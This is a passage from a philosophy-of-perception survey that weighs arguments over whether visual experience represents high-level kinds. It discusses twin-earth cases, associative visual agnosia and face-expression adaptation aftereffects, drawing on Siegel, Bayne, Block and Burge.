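The reply creates a problem for anyone who argues from how experiences feel to what they represent. Siegel can still accept the third step of her phenomenal contrast argument, that a difference in visual experience brings a difference in content, while denying that every difference in content brings a difference in experience. Her last step is harder to defend. The woodcutter's double trains on twin-pines, and his experience changes in just the way the woodcutter's does. If the woodcutter's experience changes because it comes to represent pines, the double's must change for some other reason, because his never represents pines. It is more natural to look for one explanation of both changes. Prinz thinks the change consists in something the two men share, a representation of superficial appearances.

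Prinz draws his conclusion too quickly, because the two men might share something richer than an appearance. In her 2006 paper, Siegel allowed that the experience might represent a broader kind that includes both pines and the trees that resemble them, which would still be a category. But a critic can respond to this move by imagining a planet on which everything that looks like a tree has always been plastic, and asking the same question about being a tree.

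### Stretched worlds and inverted colours

Raleigh (2022), in *Perceptual Content, Phenomenal Contrasts and Externalism*, argues that most people who use contrast arguments face a choice they have overlooked. Suppose an expert on Earth learns to spot elms, and her duplicate learns to spot "schmelms", which look the same but have different DNA. Anyone who thinks that the content of an experience determines its feel, or the other way round, must either explain the change in feel that comes with learning using only contents the duplicates share, or accept that things outside a person's body help determine what her experience is like, a view known as phenomenal externalism. Siegel once suggested that the same feel might depend on different contents in different environments, which Raleigh also classes as a kind of phenomenal externalism. He has some sympathy for phenomenal externalism, but it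 remains a minority view.

Defenders of the sparse view face the same choice, because philosophers have invented similar cases for shape and colour. In an "El Greco world", everything is like Earth but stretched in one direction. A duplicate of someone on Earth lives there and has always worn goggles that cancel the stretching. Their experiences feel alike, yet the experience that represents a square on Earth seems to represent an elongated shape there. Ned Block's "Inverted Earth" is a similar case for colour. If being an elm can't explain a felt change because it varies between duplicates, neither can being square or red. The duplicates do share the way things look to them, and elms and schmelms, for example, can both look elmish.

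Sacchi reports a similar warning from Ashby, who thinks Twin Earth arguments against the rich view would also exclude most low-level properties. But Raleigh quotes Speaks, who thinks the arguments for externalism work for natural kinds but don't clearly extend to colour and shape. Speaks may be right to treat them differently. It seems more plausible that the man in the goggles is wrong about the shapes around him than that the schmelm expert is wrong about her schmelms.

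The argument may also not apply to some high-level properties. David Chalmers suggests that concepts such as cause, friend and action do not vary between duplicates as concepts of natural kinds do. If so, the argument would count against the claim that people see pines, but not against Siegel's claim that they see a knife cutting bread. Raleigh is less sure about causation, because someone who had spent his whole life in a computer simulation might apply the word "cause" to pairs of events that the computer produced separately.

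Sacchi tries to keep kinds in experience without phenomenal externalism. A defender of the rich view can't accept all three of these claims:

- What an experience represents depends partly on the person's surroundings.
- What an experience is like depends only on the person's internal state.
- A represented property shows up in what an experience is like only if an experience with that character must represent it.

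Sacchi rejects the third. Sacchi starts from David Papineau's comparison of the felt qualities of experience with printed words, which have no meaning apart from the circumstances of their use. Sacchi thinks this comparison leaves out the fact that felt qualities, unlike ink marks, always present a look. When someone sees a tomato, her experience directly presents a tomato-like look, which plastic tomatoes and holograms also have. It indirectly presents the property of being a tomato if her environment and history make the experience represent tomatoes and if the look matches the way tomatoes normally look. If a tomato looked like an onion to her, she would not perceive its being a tomato in the relevant sense.

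Sacchi's combination is consistent, and it allows defenders of the rich view to say that people perceive tomatoes. But Prinz could accept much of it, since he already holds that people represent tigers through tiger appearances. Sacchi insists that the tomato-like look is itself a high-level property. Berit Brogaard disagrees and treats such looks as combinations of low-level and intermediate-level properties. If a tomato-like look is just a gestalt, as it may well be, then the feel of the experience guarantees only something that defenders of the sparse view already accept.

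### A principle behind the first premise

Siegel, Bayne and Sacchi don't dispute the first premise, but Başoğlu thinks that defenders of the rich view should reject it. Bayne stipulates only that the street on Twin Earth looks the same at a glance as the forest on Earth. It doesn't follow that the two experiences feel alike in every way that matters here, and a critic who simply stipulates that they do is assuming something that the rich view gives us reason to doubt.

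The premise can't rest on the claim that experiences with the same low-level character always have the same high-level character, because defenders of the rich view deny this from the start. An entomologist and a pine expert might look at the same patch of forest, and one might see a stag beetle where the other sees a pine. The claim that people with the same internal processing have experiences that feel the same isn't enough either, because Bayne doesn't say that the Earthling and the Twin-Earthling process their scenes in the same way.

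Başoğlu therefore proposes an intermediate principle, Appearance-Profile Fixation. An appearance profile is a coarse summary of how a scene looks at a glance, including how open the layout is, which way most edges run and how rough the texture is. The visual system can extract it without picking out objects. He takes the idea from research on scene gist, which Bayne also used. Under the principle, two experiences with the same appearance profile feel the same in their overall impression of the scene. Başoğlu doesn't claim that any critic has endorsed this, only that it would give the first premise the support it needs.

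This diagnosis fits streets and forests better than it fits pines. Someone who grew up with streets that look like forests will expect different things from them and behave differently in them, so he will probably differ internally from the Earthling too. But pines and twin-pines need to differ only in their hidden biology, so the woodcutter and his double can be exact internal duplicates. In that case, a critic can argue without Başoğlu's principle, using only the claim that what an experience is like depends on what is going on inside the person, which most philosophers accept.

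### The plastic pines

Başoğlu also argues that nobody who holds the rich view can accept Appearance-Profile Fixation. Suppose someone replaces all the pines around a tree expert with plastic Christmas trees that have the same coarse look, and tells her so. After some exposure, she comes to see them as fake pines. The principle implies that seeing one of them feels just like seeing a living pine. Başoğlu argues that on the rich view the two experiences must feel different, because one presents a natural kind and the other an artefact.

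He supports this with a requirement he calls the Structural-Fit Lemma. If an experience presents a certain sort of property, the experience must be organised at least roughly as properties of that sort are. For example, nothing looks both reddish and greenish at the same point, but a thing can look both reddish and yellowish, and experiences of colour have to respect these limits. Başoğlu thinks kinds have their own limits. Nothing is both a pine and a cedar, and nothing is more or less a pine, but an artefact can be both a decoration and a gift. If the expert really sees first a pine and then an artefact, this difference should appear in what her experiences are like.

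The rules for natural kinds and artefacts are not as different as this suggests. A living pine can also be a decoration and a gift. Even if nothing can be both a pine and a cedar, that seems to be something the expert knows rather than something that shows in how a tree looks. Başoğlu's other description of the case, which uses Ashby's account of stereotypes, is easier to follow. On that description, the expert's experience of a living pine fills in growth, ageing and seasonal change, while the experience of a plastic one fills in what people do with ornaments, including throwing them away.

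A defender of the sparse view can deny that the expert's experience changes. Başoğlu accepts that if it doesn't, the expert sees what she saw before and adds the label "fake" in thought. Byrne would presumably say this, since he denies that learning a fact about greebles changes how they look. The case also holds only the coarse look fixed, so after months among plastic trees an expert might begin to notice an unnatural shine on the needles, which is an appearance property. If the replicas matched real pines in every visible detail, it would be much less clear that exposure could teach her to see anything new. The plastic pines therefore illustrate what the rich view commits its defenders to, without giving defenders of the sparse view a reason to accept it.

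### Vases, faces and scrambled scenes

Başoğlu's other objection to the principle comes from experiments and familiar illusions in which the image stays the same while the experience changes. He argues only that defenders of the rich view already describe these cases as changes in high-level experience, so they have their own reasons to reject the principle. He doesn't think the cases alone show that the change is perceptual. If a defender of the sparse view can explain the same changes as differences in how people group what they see, the cases count against the principle without supporting the rich view.

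Ambiguous figures are easy to explain in this way. In Rubin's figure, people see either a white vase against a black background or two black faces in profile against a white one. The same contour bounds the vase in one case and the faces in the other, and the region on the far side seems to continue behind it. The viewer therefore experiences different shapes and a different arrangement in depth. The Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as facing either of two ways, looks like a cube both times, so the category doesn't even change. Başoğlu himself cites studies in which the visual system assigns the same edge sometimes to one side and sometimes to the other.

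Mooney faces are a harder case. These pure black-and-white pictures look like scattered blobs until the viewer gets a hint, and then look like a face, sometimes with an expression. A defender of the sparse view can say that the viewer first sees flat patches and then sees some of them as shadows on a single solid shape, with a nose and a brow. That is a large change in experienced shape, and a picture of a shop-window dummy could produce the same change. But the hint works because the viewer learns from it that there is a face to find. If the visual system groups the blobs correctly only by using stored information about faces, it may represent more than appearances, even if the viewer's experience presents only the resulting shape.

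Başoğlu also discusses experiments in which people classified the same photographs first as natural or built and then as open or enclosed. He thinks people may experience a coastal scene as natural during the first task and as open during the second. Grouping may not be needed to explain their answers. People could attend to the vegetation for one question and to the layout for the other, or the scene could look the same throughout while they answer different questions about it.

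His last cases use pairs of images with the same coarse statistics, one showing a real scene and the other a computer-made scramble. One may look like a walkable corridor and the other like a jumble of surfaces. Wallis and colleagues found in 2019 that people can often tell such images apart. This is a clear counterexample to Appearance-Profile Fixation, but the sparse view can explain it because the scrambling changes the shapes of things and how they fit together.

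The obvious repair is to require that two experiences match in grouping and depth as well as in coarse look. Başoğlu replies that we would then have no reason to expect a match between a forest and a street on Twin Earth, and that critics would have to keep adding stipulations to get one. He is right about forests and streets, but a twin-pine could match a pine needle for needle, and the woodcutter and his double would group the branches alike. Unless their surroundings can affect what their experiences are like, training changes how the trees look in the same way for both men, even though only one of them has ever seen a pine.

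## A patient who sees shapes but not what things are

Brain damage may provide the other kind of case, in which a person still sees an object's shape but no longer recognises its category. Visual agnosia is a failure to recognise things by sight that poor eyesight, language or intelligence can't explain. Since Heinrich Lissauer wrote about it in 1890, most researchers have distinguished two forms. People with apperceptive agnosia can't perceive shapes properly, and they copy drawings badly. People with associative agnosia seem to perceive shapes well enough but don't know what they are looking at.

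*Visual Agnosia* (Farah, 2004) gives three criteria for associative visual agnosia. The patient fails to recognise many kinds of object by sight, whether he has to name them, sort them or mime their use. He recognises them normally by touch, sound or a verbal definition. And his visual perception seems good enough to recognise them, which researchers usually check by asking him to copy things he can't recognise.

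Bayne argues for the rich view using the case of a patient whom the neurologists Rubens and Benson described in 1971. A sudden drop in blood pressure had damaged this middle-aged man's brain. His language and general mental state were normal and his sight was sharp, although he was blind in the right half of his visual field. For his first three weeks in hospital, he did not know what was on his plate until he tasted it. He described a stethoscope as a long cord with something round attached and wondered whether it was a watch. He thought a can opener could be a key and a key might be a file. He couldn't name a cigarette lighter until the examiner lit it. He identified objects immediately when he touched them.

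Yet he made excellent copies of line drawings without being able to say what they showed. He easily matched drawings of objects he couldn't identify, and he could tell apart subtly different abstract patterns. Some of his errors came from treating flaws in the paper or ink as part of the pattern. He could match identical objects but could not group clothing with clothing or food with food. He still had at least one category, because he always recognised a drawing of a face as a face, even though he sometimes confused an animal's face with a man's.

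### Bayne's argument

Bayne's argument is a phenomenal contrast argument that starts from a loss of recognition instead of a gain:

- The patient's visual experience has changed since his injury.
- His experience still represents appearance properties as it did before, because he can still do the things that require only those.
- What he has lost is the perception of categories.
- So normal visual experience represents categories, such as being a stethoscope or a comb.

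Critics of the woodcutter example could say that he had learned to see a new shape, and nobody had tested which shapes he saw before and after his training. Rubens and Benson tested their patient's perception of shape, so Bayne doesn't have to rely on anyone's impression that it stayed the same. A change in the patient's concepts is also an unlikely explanation, because people with associative agnosia can generally still reason about pipes and recognise them by touch. Bayne does note some evidence that the condition slightly affects their knowledge too.

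Defenders of the sparse view usually explain contrasts by finding a difference in appearance. The philosopher Michael Tye says that French sounds different to someone who has learned it partly because she hears the boundaries between words more clearly. Bayne accepts this but doubts that there is always such a difference. He imagines suddenly recognising a distant dog in poor light, and sees no reason why anything low-level in the experience must change at that moment. But the viewer might start to see a dim blob as having a head and legs, which would be a change in experienced shape. Agnosia gives Bayne a stronger case if the patient's perception of shape really was intact.

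Bayne adds that the rich view could be true even if high-level experience never changed unless low-level experience changed too. People may experience causation, for example, only by experiencing where things are and when they move. This is a good defence of the rich view, but it doesn't help the argument from agnosia. If the patient's experience of shape also changed, that change might explain the whole contrast.

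### Was his perception of shape intact?

A good copy doesn't show that the person who drew it saw the original normally. Farah watched a patient copy drawings he couldn't recognise, of a pen, a tea bag and a ring. The copies were impressive, but he drew very slowly and kept pausing to check each line against the original. She thinks his technique was abnormal, even allowing that he was in effect drawing nonsense figures.

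Patients with associative agnosia also tend to do best with real objects, less well with photographs and worst with line drawings, and they do much worse when they see a picture only briefly. They mostly mistake objects for others with a similar shape. Farah showed one patient a picture of a baseball bat on four occasions, and he called it a paddle, a knife, a baster and a thermometer. She argues that if the damage had affected only his access to the meanings of things, he should also have confused objects with related meanings.

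Other tests point to a specific difficulty with whole shapes. In 1982, Ratcliff and Newcombe reported on a patient who could copy both possible figures and impossible ones (drawings of solids that could not exist) but couldn't tell which were which. Each part of an impossible figure looks fine, so noticing the problem requires seeing how the parts fit together. De Renzi and Lucchelli's patient did badly at picking out overlapping drawings of objects. She was just as far behind other people when the shapes were meaningless, so they didn't do better only because they recognised the objects.

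These findings give defenders of the sparse view a good reply. Jagnow described a shape gestalt as a structure of parts within a whole, and many of these patients seem unable to see that structure. Rubens and Benson's patient showed signs of the same difficulty. After three weeks he could name many common objects, but he did much worse if the examiner covered any part of one. When the examiner told him what an object was, he usually nodded and said, "Yes, I see it now." Often he could then point out the stem and bowl of a pipe, or the laces, sole and heel of a shoe. The name may have helped him divide the shape into its parts, as happens when someone suddenly sees the dog in Jagnow's drawing. Or he may have worked out where the stem must be from what he knew about pipes.

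Bayne admits that pure cases of associative agnosia are rare, but he counts this patient as one, citing the patient's skill at matching and excellent immediate recall of what he had seen. He also argues that we don't need pure cases, because researchers have found patients with agnosia whose low-level impairments are no worse than those of people without it. This is a good reason to think that poor sensory function doesn't by itself cause agnosia. But it doesn't rule out the loss of gestalts unless the comparison covers the perception of whole shapes. Skill at matching doesn't rule it out either, because someone can match two drawings by comparing them line by line.

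Later case studies conflict on whether pure cases exist. Delvenne, Seron and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for perceptual deficits in associative visual (prosop)agnosia*, found perceptual problems in a patient who had seemed to fit the classic definition. By contrast, Fery and Morais (2003) described a patient, DJ, who had difficulty with real objects, colour pictures and line drawings, although his visual perception was intact on several tests. Anaki, Kaufman and colleagues (2007) titled their case study *Associative (prosop)agnosia without (apparent) perceptual deficits*. The word "apparent" is reasonable because a more sensitive test might always find a deficit that earlier ones missed.

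A patient may also score poorly on a shape test for reasons other than abnormal shape perception. *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia* (2024) describes a woman with a related disorder that affects naming things by sight. She matched lengths, sizes and orientations normally but did badly with overlapping figures. Her doctors suggest this may be because she was blind in the right half of her visual field or tended to neglect that side. Rubens and Benson's patient had the same kind of blindness, so a poor score on overlapping figures would not have proved that he saw shapes abnormally.

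Some patients can recognise things when they have more visual information. *Visual Agnosia for Line Drawings and Silhouettes* (Hiraoka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2009) describes a woman who precisely copied line drawings she couldn't name, but recognised real objects and photographs of them. The woman in *Static Visual Agnosia Following Awake Resection of a Left Frontal Low-Grade Glioma* (2025) could not recognise still pictures of familiar things, but did better with real objects and moving things. These women could still recognise categories by sight, so they are poor examples for Bayne. Rubens and Benson's patient is a better example because he couldn't recognise real objects by sight either.

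### Did his experience change?

Even if the patient saw shapes normally, Bayne still has to show that the patient's visual experience changed. Bayne finds this "extremely plausible", but admits that we have no direct access to that experience. Briscoe, in *Cognitive Penetration and the Reach of Phenomenal Content*, objects that this begs the question. The passage Bayne quotes from Rubens and Benson describes what the man could and could not do. It is compatible with the possibility that a pipe looked the same to him as it always had, and that he lost only the ability to recognize it by sight.

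Bayne expects his opponents to distinguish several senses of "looks". "It looks like a pipe" can mean that the thing's appearance is a reason to believe it is a pipe, or that it looks the way pipes do, or it can describe what seeing it is like. Opponents can accept that agnosia changes how things look in the first two senses but deny that it changes what seeing them is like. Bayne asks why anyone should deny that last change. Briscoe replies that Bayne needs a reason to assert it. That seems right, since Bayne is trying to persuade people who don't already accept the rich view.

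Patients' reports of their own experience could supply that reason, since they once saw things normally and can compare. Rubens and Benson's patient said "Yes, I see it now" after hearing the name, which suggests that something changed for him. But when the examiner asked what he would say if the last object were not really a pipe, he said he would take the examiner's word for it. He never wavered like this about things he touched or heard.

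Farah also quotes a more revealing account, from a man whom Pallis described in 1955. He had prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise faces, but he recognised objects and line drawings promptly. He did not know his wife when she walked past his bed, and at his club he once asked a steward about a stranger who turned out to be his own reflection. He said that he could see the eyes, nose and mouth clearly but that "they just don't add up", and that they seemed "chalked in, like on a blackboard". It is hard to believe that faces looked to him just as they had before, so Bayne is probably right that some agnosias change visual experience. But the man reports that the features no longer combine as they should, and how they combine is an appearance property. His account therefore also gives us a reason to doubt that appearance content stays the same.

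### Recognition and belief

Bayne also argues against Tye's account of recognition, on which someone recognises a pipe by sight when her visual experience leads her to believe that it is a pipe. If Tye is right, the patient may have lost only beliefs, and none of his visual experience. Bayne replies that recognition doesn't depend on belief in this way, because a pipe still looks like a pipe whatever one believes about it. Briscoe points out that Bayne's opponents can accept this if "looks" doesn't describe what the experience is like.

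Bayne's better argument is that giving the patient the right belief doesn't cure him. If an examiner tells him that the object is a pipe, he will believe it. Rubens and Benson's patient seemed to recognise things after hearing their names, but Bayne thinks this effect was only temporary and other case reports don't mention it. Tye could answer that the belief comes from the examiner rather than from the patient's experience. So Bayne imagines a patient with a condition that makes him believe that everything he looks at is a pipe. This man's visual experience does cause his belief, but Bayne doubts that the belief would restore what is missing from his experience.

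Briscoe objects that Bayne, in using this example, again assumes that something is missing from the experience. Briscoe also argues that such a freak belief should not count as recognition. According to most psychological theories, recognising a pipe requires perceiving features such as its shape and size and comparing it with a stored representation of pipes. Briscoe is right that the example doesn't refute a theory of this kind. But his answer implies that recognition is more than an experience followed by a belief. If the visual system makes the comparison, it may itself represent pipes, unless it stores only their typical shape. If it does represent pipes, that would be a problem for Byrne's account of the visual module, even if nobody ever experiences a pipe as a pipe.

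### Losing access to what one knows

*Assessing higher-order visual functions* (2025) gives the standard clinical definition of associative agnosia, in which high-level perception is intact but cannot activate information about what the thing is. DJ fits this definition. He understood the meanings of things from words but not from pictures, so he still had the knowledge but couldn't reach it through sight. A defender of the sparse view can say that he had lost nothing from his visual experience.

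Albert, Reches and Silverberg (1975), in *Associative visual agnosia without alexia*, gave a more complicated diagnosis of a man who could see, draw, describe and match things he couldn't recognise, and who understood written words. They attributed his disorder to the combination of a disconnection between vision and language across the two halves of his brain and a specific failure to categorise meaningful things he saw. The second fault is close to what Bayne needs for his argument, but the diagnosis doesn't settle whether categorising things by sight belongs to perception or to thought.

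Charnallet, Carbonnel and colleagues (2008), in *Associative Visual Agnosia*, say that on current theories their patient must have had damage to both structural descriptions and visual semantics. Structural descriptions are stored records of the shapes of familiar objects, and visual semantics is knowledge of what the things one sees are. They prefer to explain the case by how people remember particular episodes, but the distinction is useful here. Jagnow thinks the visual system needs stored information like structural descriptions to divide a shape into parts, so someone who lost them might no longer see the gestalts of familiar things. Bayne therefore needs a patient who has kept structural descriptions and lost only visual semantics.

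If Farah is right to doubt that perception and memory are separate in this way, there may be no such patients. A conventional computer recognises an object by comparing a description of it with descriptions held in memory. In a neural network, knowledge consists of the strengths of the connections between units. An image sets off activity that spreads through these connections until it settles into a stable pattern, which serves as both the percept and the memory. If the brain works like this, it makes little sense to describe agnosia, in the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber's phrase, as "a normal percept stripped of its meaning". Bayne would welcome part of this conclusion, because he thinks that meaning belongs to the percept. But the same conclusion makes it less likely that brain damage could remove the meaning and leave the perception of shape untouched.

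### Results that would separate the two views

To decide between the views, we would need a patient who passes tests of whole shapes as well as tests of detail. He would have to spot impossible figures, separate overlapping nonsense shapes and recognise a shape from fragments of its outline, all at normal speed. He would also have to tell drawings of real objects from drawings of invented ones made of mismatched parts, which would suggest that he still has stored information about familiar shapes. If he could do all this but could not match a closed umbrella with an open one, he would still perceive gestalts but no longer perceive the category. If every patient who fails to categorise things also fails some of the shape tests, agnosia gives us no reason to prefer Bayne's explanation to one that appeals to gestalts.

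These tests would show what the patient's visual system can still do. To learn about his experience, we would have to ask him whether familiar things look different than they did before his injury. If he said they looked the same but he couldn't tell what they were, that would support Briscoe's reading. If he said they looked different, that would support Bayne's, although he might be describing a feeling of unfamiliarity. The examiner could tell him each object's name to see whether the difference remains once he knows what the object is. If the name made the object look normal again, she would have to check whether he had also become better at finding its parts.

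A partly recovered patient would be especially useful. Rubens and Benson's patient sometimes named an object correctly and later misnamed it. If someone like him did equally well on the shape tests both times, but said the object had looked different when he recognised it, a defender of the sparse view could no longer easily explain that difference by a change in the gestalt.

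## Adapting to angry and fearful faces

Experimenters can also change how a thing looks to a healthy person without changing the thing itself. Aristotle noticed that people who turn away from a fast river see things at rest as moving. In the waterfall illusion, stationary things seem to move upwards after someone stares at falling water for a while. Similarly, after someone looks for a while at lines that lean left, vertical lines seem to lean right. These illusions are aftereffects, and adaptation is the change in the perceiver that produces them.

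On the simplest explanation, some brain cells respond most strongly to a particular tilt or direction of motion. Long exposure to it makes them respond less, so cells tuned to other tilts or directions have more influence on what the person sees next. Some aftereffects last for days, so this can't be the whole explanation. But any explanation seems to need a process sensitive to tilt or direction in particular, which is why researchers treat an aftereffect as a sign that vision represents the property. Witthoft, Sha and colleagues (2018) quote the vision scientist John Mollon's version of this idea, "if it adapts, it's there", in *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*.

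Motion and tilt are appearance properties, but people also adapt to the expression, sex and age of faces. Block argues in *Seeing-As in the Light of Vision Science* (2014) that the resulting aftereffects can show where seeing ends and judging begins. *Seeing fast and thinking slow* gives an everyday example. A parent collecting a child from school sees a broad smile and raised eyebrows, has the impression that the child is happy, and later works out that the child must have got good grades. The conclusion about grades comes from thought, but the impression of happiness could come from either perception or thought. Block considers three possibilities. The visual system may represent the emotion in the face, it may represent only a complex of shapes that happy faces have, or the viewer may see only shapes and then judge that the face is happy. He thinks only experiments can tell these apart.

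### Block's evidence

Block borrows three photographs from *Factors contributing to the adaptation aftereffects of facial expression* (Butler, Oruc and colleagues, 2007). One shows an angry face, another shows a fearful face, and the face between them could be either. Staring at the fearful face for a minute makes the middle face look angry, and staring at the angry face makes it look fearful.

A viewer who sees an angry or fearful face might adapt only to the lines of the mouth and brow. Butler and colleagues therefore examined how much adaptation to local curvature, shape and orientation contributes to the aftereffect. Block reports that the aftereffect weakens, but does not disappear, when these low-level properties vary and the expression stays the same. He thinks low-level properties could explain this only in "baroque" combinations.

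Other results from the same experiments are less helpful to Block. According to *Face Distortion Aftereffects Evoked by Featureless First-Order Stimulus Configurations*, Butler and colleagues found that elements that are not parts of a face can produce an expression aftereffect if they form a face-like arrangement. Such an arrangement has no emotion, so the finding suggests that people adapt to its form. Block could reply that the visual system mistakenly represents the arrangement as a fearful face.

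Block finds further evidence in a 2010 experiment by Susilo, McKone and Edwards. The eyes, nose and mouth make a rough letter T, which becomes taller as the eyes move up. People stared for four seconds at a face or a T of one of three heights, and then judged whether another face or T was longer or shorter. Staring at a long shape makes the next one look shorter. If people saw faces only through general shape perception, adapting to a T should affect a face as much as adapting to another face does. This was nearly true of upside-down faces, for which only 8 per cent of the aftereffect was specific to faces, but for upright faces the figure was 55 per cent.

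Block concludes that face-specific representations play a slightly larger part than general ones in seeing upright faces. He admits that low-level differences might still explain the result. For example, eyebrows curve the other way when a face is upside down. Also, the experiment was about the proportions of faces, so it can't show that vision represents anger or fear, though it gives some reason to think that vision treats faces specially.

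Block returns to tilt to show that adaptation belongs to perception, not judgement. In an experiment by Schwiedrzik and colleagues, people reported the tilt of one grid and then of a second, ambiguous one. They tended to give the same answer twice. But adaptation to the first grid's actual tilt pushed the second answer in the opposite direction, whether or not they had judged the first tilt correctly. Brain scans linked adaptation only to early visual areas.

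Block adds that thoughts don't seem to adapt. People's view of a morally ambiguous situation doesn't flip back and forth, as their perception of an ambiguous picture does. He explains that perception is for registering new information, whereas thought also needs to retain old information. Phillips and Firestone's *Visual adaptation and the purpose of perception* focuses on this connection between perception's purpose and its distinguishing features, which Block develops in his later book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*.

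Block infers from this evidence that the visual system represents fear in faces, as well as other emotions, gender and race. He does not extend the claim to kinds such as teacups.

### Fish on number and experience

Block's experiments concern what the visual system represents. The philosopher William Fish had already used aftereffects to argue about conscious experience. In a 2013 paper, he separates what an experience presents from how people interpret it. As Smortchkova explains in *After-effects and the Reach of Perceptual Content*, Fish observes that the properties everyone agrees experience presents, such as colour, shape and motion, are all susceptible to aftereffects. He thinks that if another property is susceptible, the best explanation is that experience presents it too.

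Fish draws on an experiment by David Burr and John Ross in which people adapted to patches of dots. Two patches with equal numbers of dots then looked unequal. Fish points out that as the effect fades, no dots seem to appear or vanish, but the viewer comes to realise that the patches are equally numerous. Briscoe replies that people may be adapting to the density of the dots, which is a matter of texture.

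Some researchers doubt that adaptation to number exists at all and offer an "old news hypothesis" instead. In *Number adaptation*, Burr, Anobile and Arrighi (2024) argue that the effects this hypothesis predicts are far too small to explain what people see. If they are right, vision represents a property missing from Siegel's list. But a defender of the sparse view could add number to the list without conceding that vision represents categories such as pine or apple.

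Fish's inference from aftereffects to conscious experience is also doubtful. Smortchkova notes that tilted lines can produce an aftereffect even when the viewer is unaware of them, so a person can adapt to a property without consciously experiencing it. Fish could reply that the viewer does experience the lines she sees afterwards as tilted. Adaptation to a particular person's face fits his view better, because it disappears if the viewer is unaware of the face. But this shows only that she must be aware of the face, and she might see it just as a shape.

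### How much comes from curves

Looking at a curve makes a straight line seem to bend the other way, and in 2008 Xu and colleagues found that it can also affect the expression people see in a face. *On the hierarchical inheritance of aftereffects in the visual system*, which Dickinson and Badcock published in 2013, reports that an angle in the mouth of an otherwise unaltered face is enough to produce an emotion aftereffect. Perhaps, then, emotion aftereffects occur because people adapt to a bent line, which makes the next mouth seem to bend the opposite way and so changes the expression they see.

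In a later study, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2012) found that this can't be the full explanation. When they surrounded the adapting curve with other curves, the curvature aftereffect shrank much more than the expression aftereffect. When they surrounded an adapting face with other faces, the reverse happened. Showing a cartoon face for less time also weakened the curvature aftereffect more than the expression aftereffect. If the expression aftereffect came only from adaptation to curves, the two should have shrunk together. Some adaptation therefore seems to happen at a later stage of vision, but that stage might represent happiness or only the overall shape of a happy face.

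Burge raises this difficulty in *Reply to Block* (2014). He thinks Block is probably right that the visual system represents faces and some expressions, but he denies that adaptation can show it. People can see a face as angry only by seeing its shapes, so adapting to those shapes will also change how they classify the face, whether the classification happens in the visual system or in thought.

Burge gives the example of a piano expert who may have learned to notice the shapes that distinguish types of piano. She might adapt to those shapes and then identify the next piano differently, but Burge sees no evidence that her visual system represents pianos. He therefore says that adaptation tests alone can't give even preliminary evidence that a high-level representation is perceptual.

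This weakens Block's use of the T experiment considerably. A T has only the rough proportions of a face, so the 55 per cent that did not carry over might come from adaptation to shapes that faces have and Ts lack. Burge also answers the charge that low-level explanations are baroque. The visual system can group many specific shapes as instances of one general shape, as it may do with bananas of different sizes and curves. Such a group need not be important in geometry. But Burge thinks people would not group the shapes of faces as they do if faces didn't matter to them, so the grouping makes sense only in connection with faces.

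Burge also doesn't accept that an effect must be perceptual if it doesn't depend on judgement. For example, a person's mental map of a place can change without her judging anything. He would combine adaptation with other evidence, such as where in the brain a process occurs, how people acquire it and whether it depends on where light strikes the retina. He praises a 2013 study by Rolfs, Dambacher and Cavanagh for combining adaptation with evidence about retinal position to argue that people perceive causation. Such evidence bears on Byrne's suggestion that when one ball launches another, vision represents only a pattern of positions and timings.

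### Looking angry or being called angry

The psychologist Katherine Storrs asked in 2015 whether these aftereffects are perceptual at all, a worry that Smortchkova explains. An experimenter can measure a tilt aftereffect by having the viewer adjust lines in an adapted part of the visual field until they match lines in an unadapted part, so the viewer never has to decide what counts as tilted. Face aftereffects spread across the visual field, which leaves no unaffected part for comparison. Experimenters instead ask whether a face is, for example, male or female. The answer depends both on how the face looks and on where the viewer sets the boundary between male and female, and adaptation might move only the boundary.

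Witthoft and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by timing people's answers. Six volunteers looked at a happy or a sad face for 30 seconds and then judged a series of faces with expressions between the two. They saw the first face again for two seconds before each new one. They called 58.3 per cent of the test faces sad after the happy face, and 62.8 per cent happy after the sad face. The test faces were half the size of the first face, which makes adaptation to particular lines less likely.

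The analysis assumes that a viewer collects evidence from the face until she has enough for one of the two answers. If adaptation altered only the evidence, response times should shift along with the choices. Instead, people answered faster overall, especially when they chose the expression opposite to the one they had adapted to. Witthoft and colleagues infer that adaptation changed both the sensory evidence and how much of it people required for each answer. Storrs's suspicion is therefore partly right, but the shift doesn't seem to lie entirely in people's decisions.

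Other results partly support her suspicion. Ng, Boynton and Fine (2008), in *Face adaptation does not improve performance on search or discrimination tasks*, confirmed that adaptation changes the ethnicity and gender that people see in faces, but detected no effect on how well people searched for faces or told them apart. However, Smortchkova cites a study in which adapting to trustworthy faces made people better at discriminating trustworthiness, so the evidence is mixed.

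Helton suggests that thought has aftereffects too. Someone who has been reading about enormous houses may immediately judge an average house to be small. Smortchkova thinks the resemblance is superficial, because that person can correct the judgment by thinking about what houses are usually like, whereas knowing about an aftereffect doesn't make it go away. She admits that nobody has tested this kind of correction in the house example, but the difference is plausible, and it makes ordinary thought an unlikely source of the aftereffects with faces.

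Smortchkova proposes that the decision may take place inside a perceptual module, which would represent appearances and automatically move the boundary between two categories. In support, she cites a 2008 experiment by Bestelmeyer and colleagues. People showed the aftereffect with male and female faces but not with female and exaggeratedly female ones, although the faces in each pair differed structurally by the same amount. She concludes that an aftereffect can occur without perception representing the high-level property.

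This seems to be a problem for defenders of the sparse view. If a module sorts faces into male and female, its output seems to be a category, and Byrne has promised to give up the sparse view if a visual module has rich outputs. To keep the view, he would have to say that the module sorts faces only by general shape, and that people learn separately what the two shapes mean.

### Social vision and belief

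Toribio approaches expressions through research on social vision, the study of how people pick up emotions and intentions by sight. Adams and colleagues, who work in this field, report that people spot anger faster on men's faces than on women's. They think the visual system evolved to detect such dangers quickly, and that a person's knowledge and internal state strongly influence what she sees.

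Toribio asks whether being sensitive to anger amounts to experiencing it. She distinguishes experiences from judgements. Someone who judges that two lines are unequal when she knows they are equal is irrational, but someone to whom they only look unequal is not. Similarly, an actor's face can look furious to a spectator who knows that the actor is calm. In Voltolini's summary, Toribio counts a state as perceptual if it is involuntary and the perceiver can't amend it. The look of anger seems to meet both conditions, so it belongs to sensory experience rather than to a later judgement.

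Siegel has argued that if experience is rich, then beliefs and other prior states can penetrate it. Toribio replies that the features that make the look of anger perceptual count against this. If the spectator's knowledge can't remove the look, it would be odd to say that her beliefs produced it. Toribio claims only that the rich view gives us no reason to expect cognitive penetration, not that it never occurs. She seems right, although beliefs that can't change a look at the time might still have helped shape it over years of learning.

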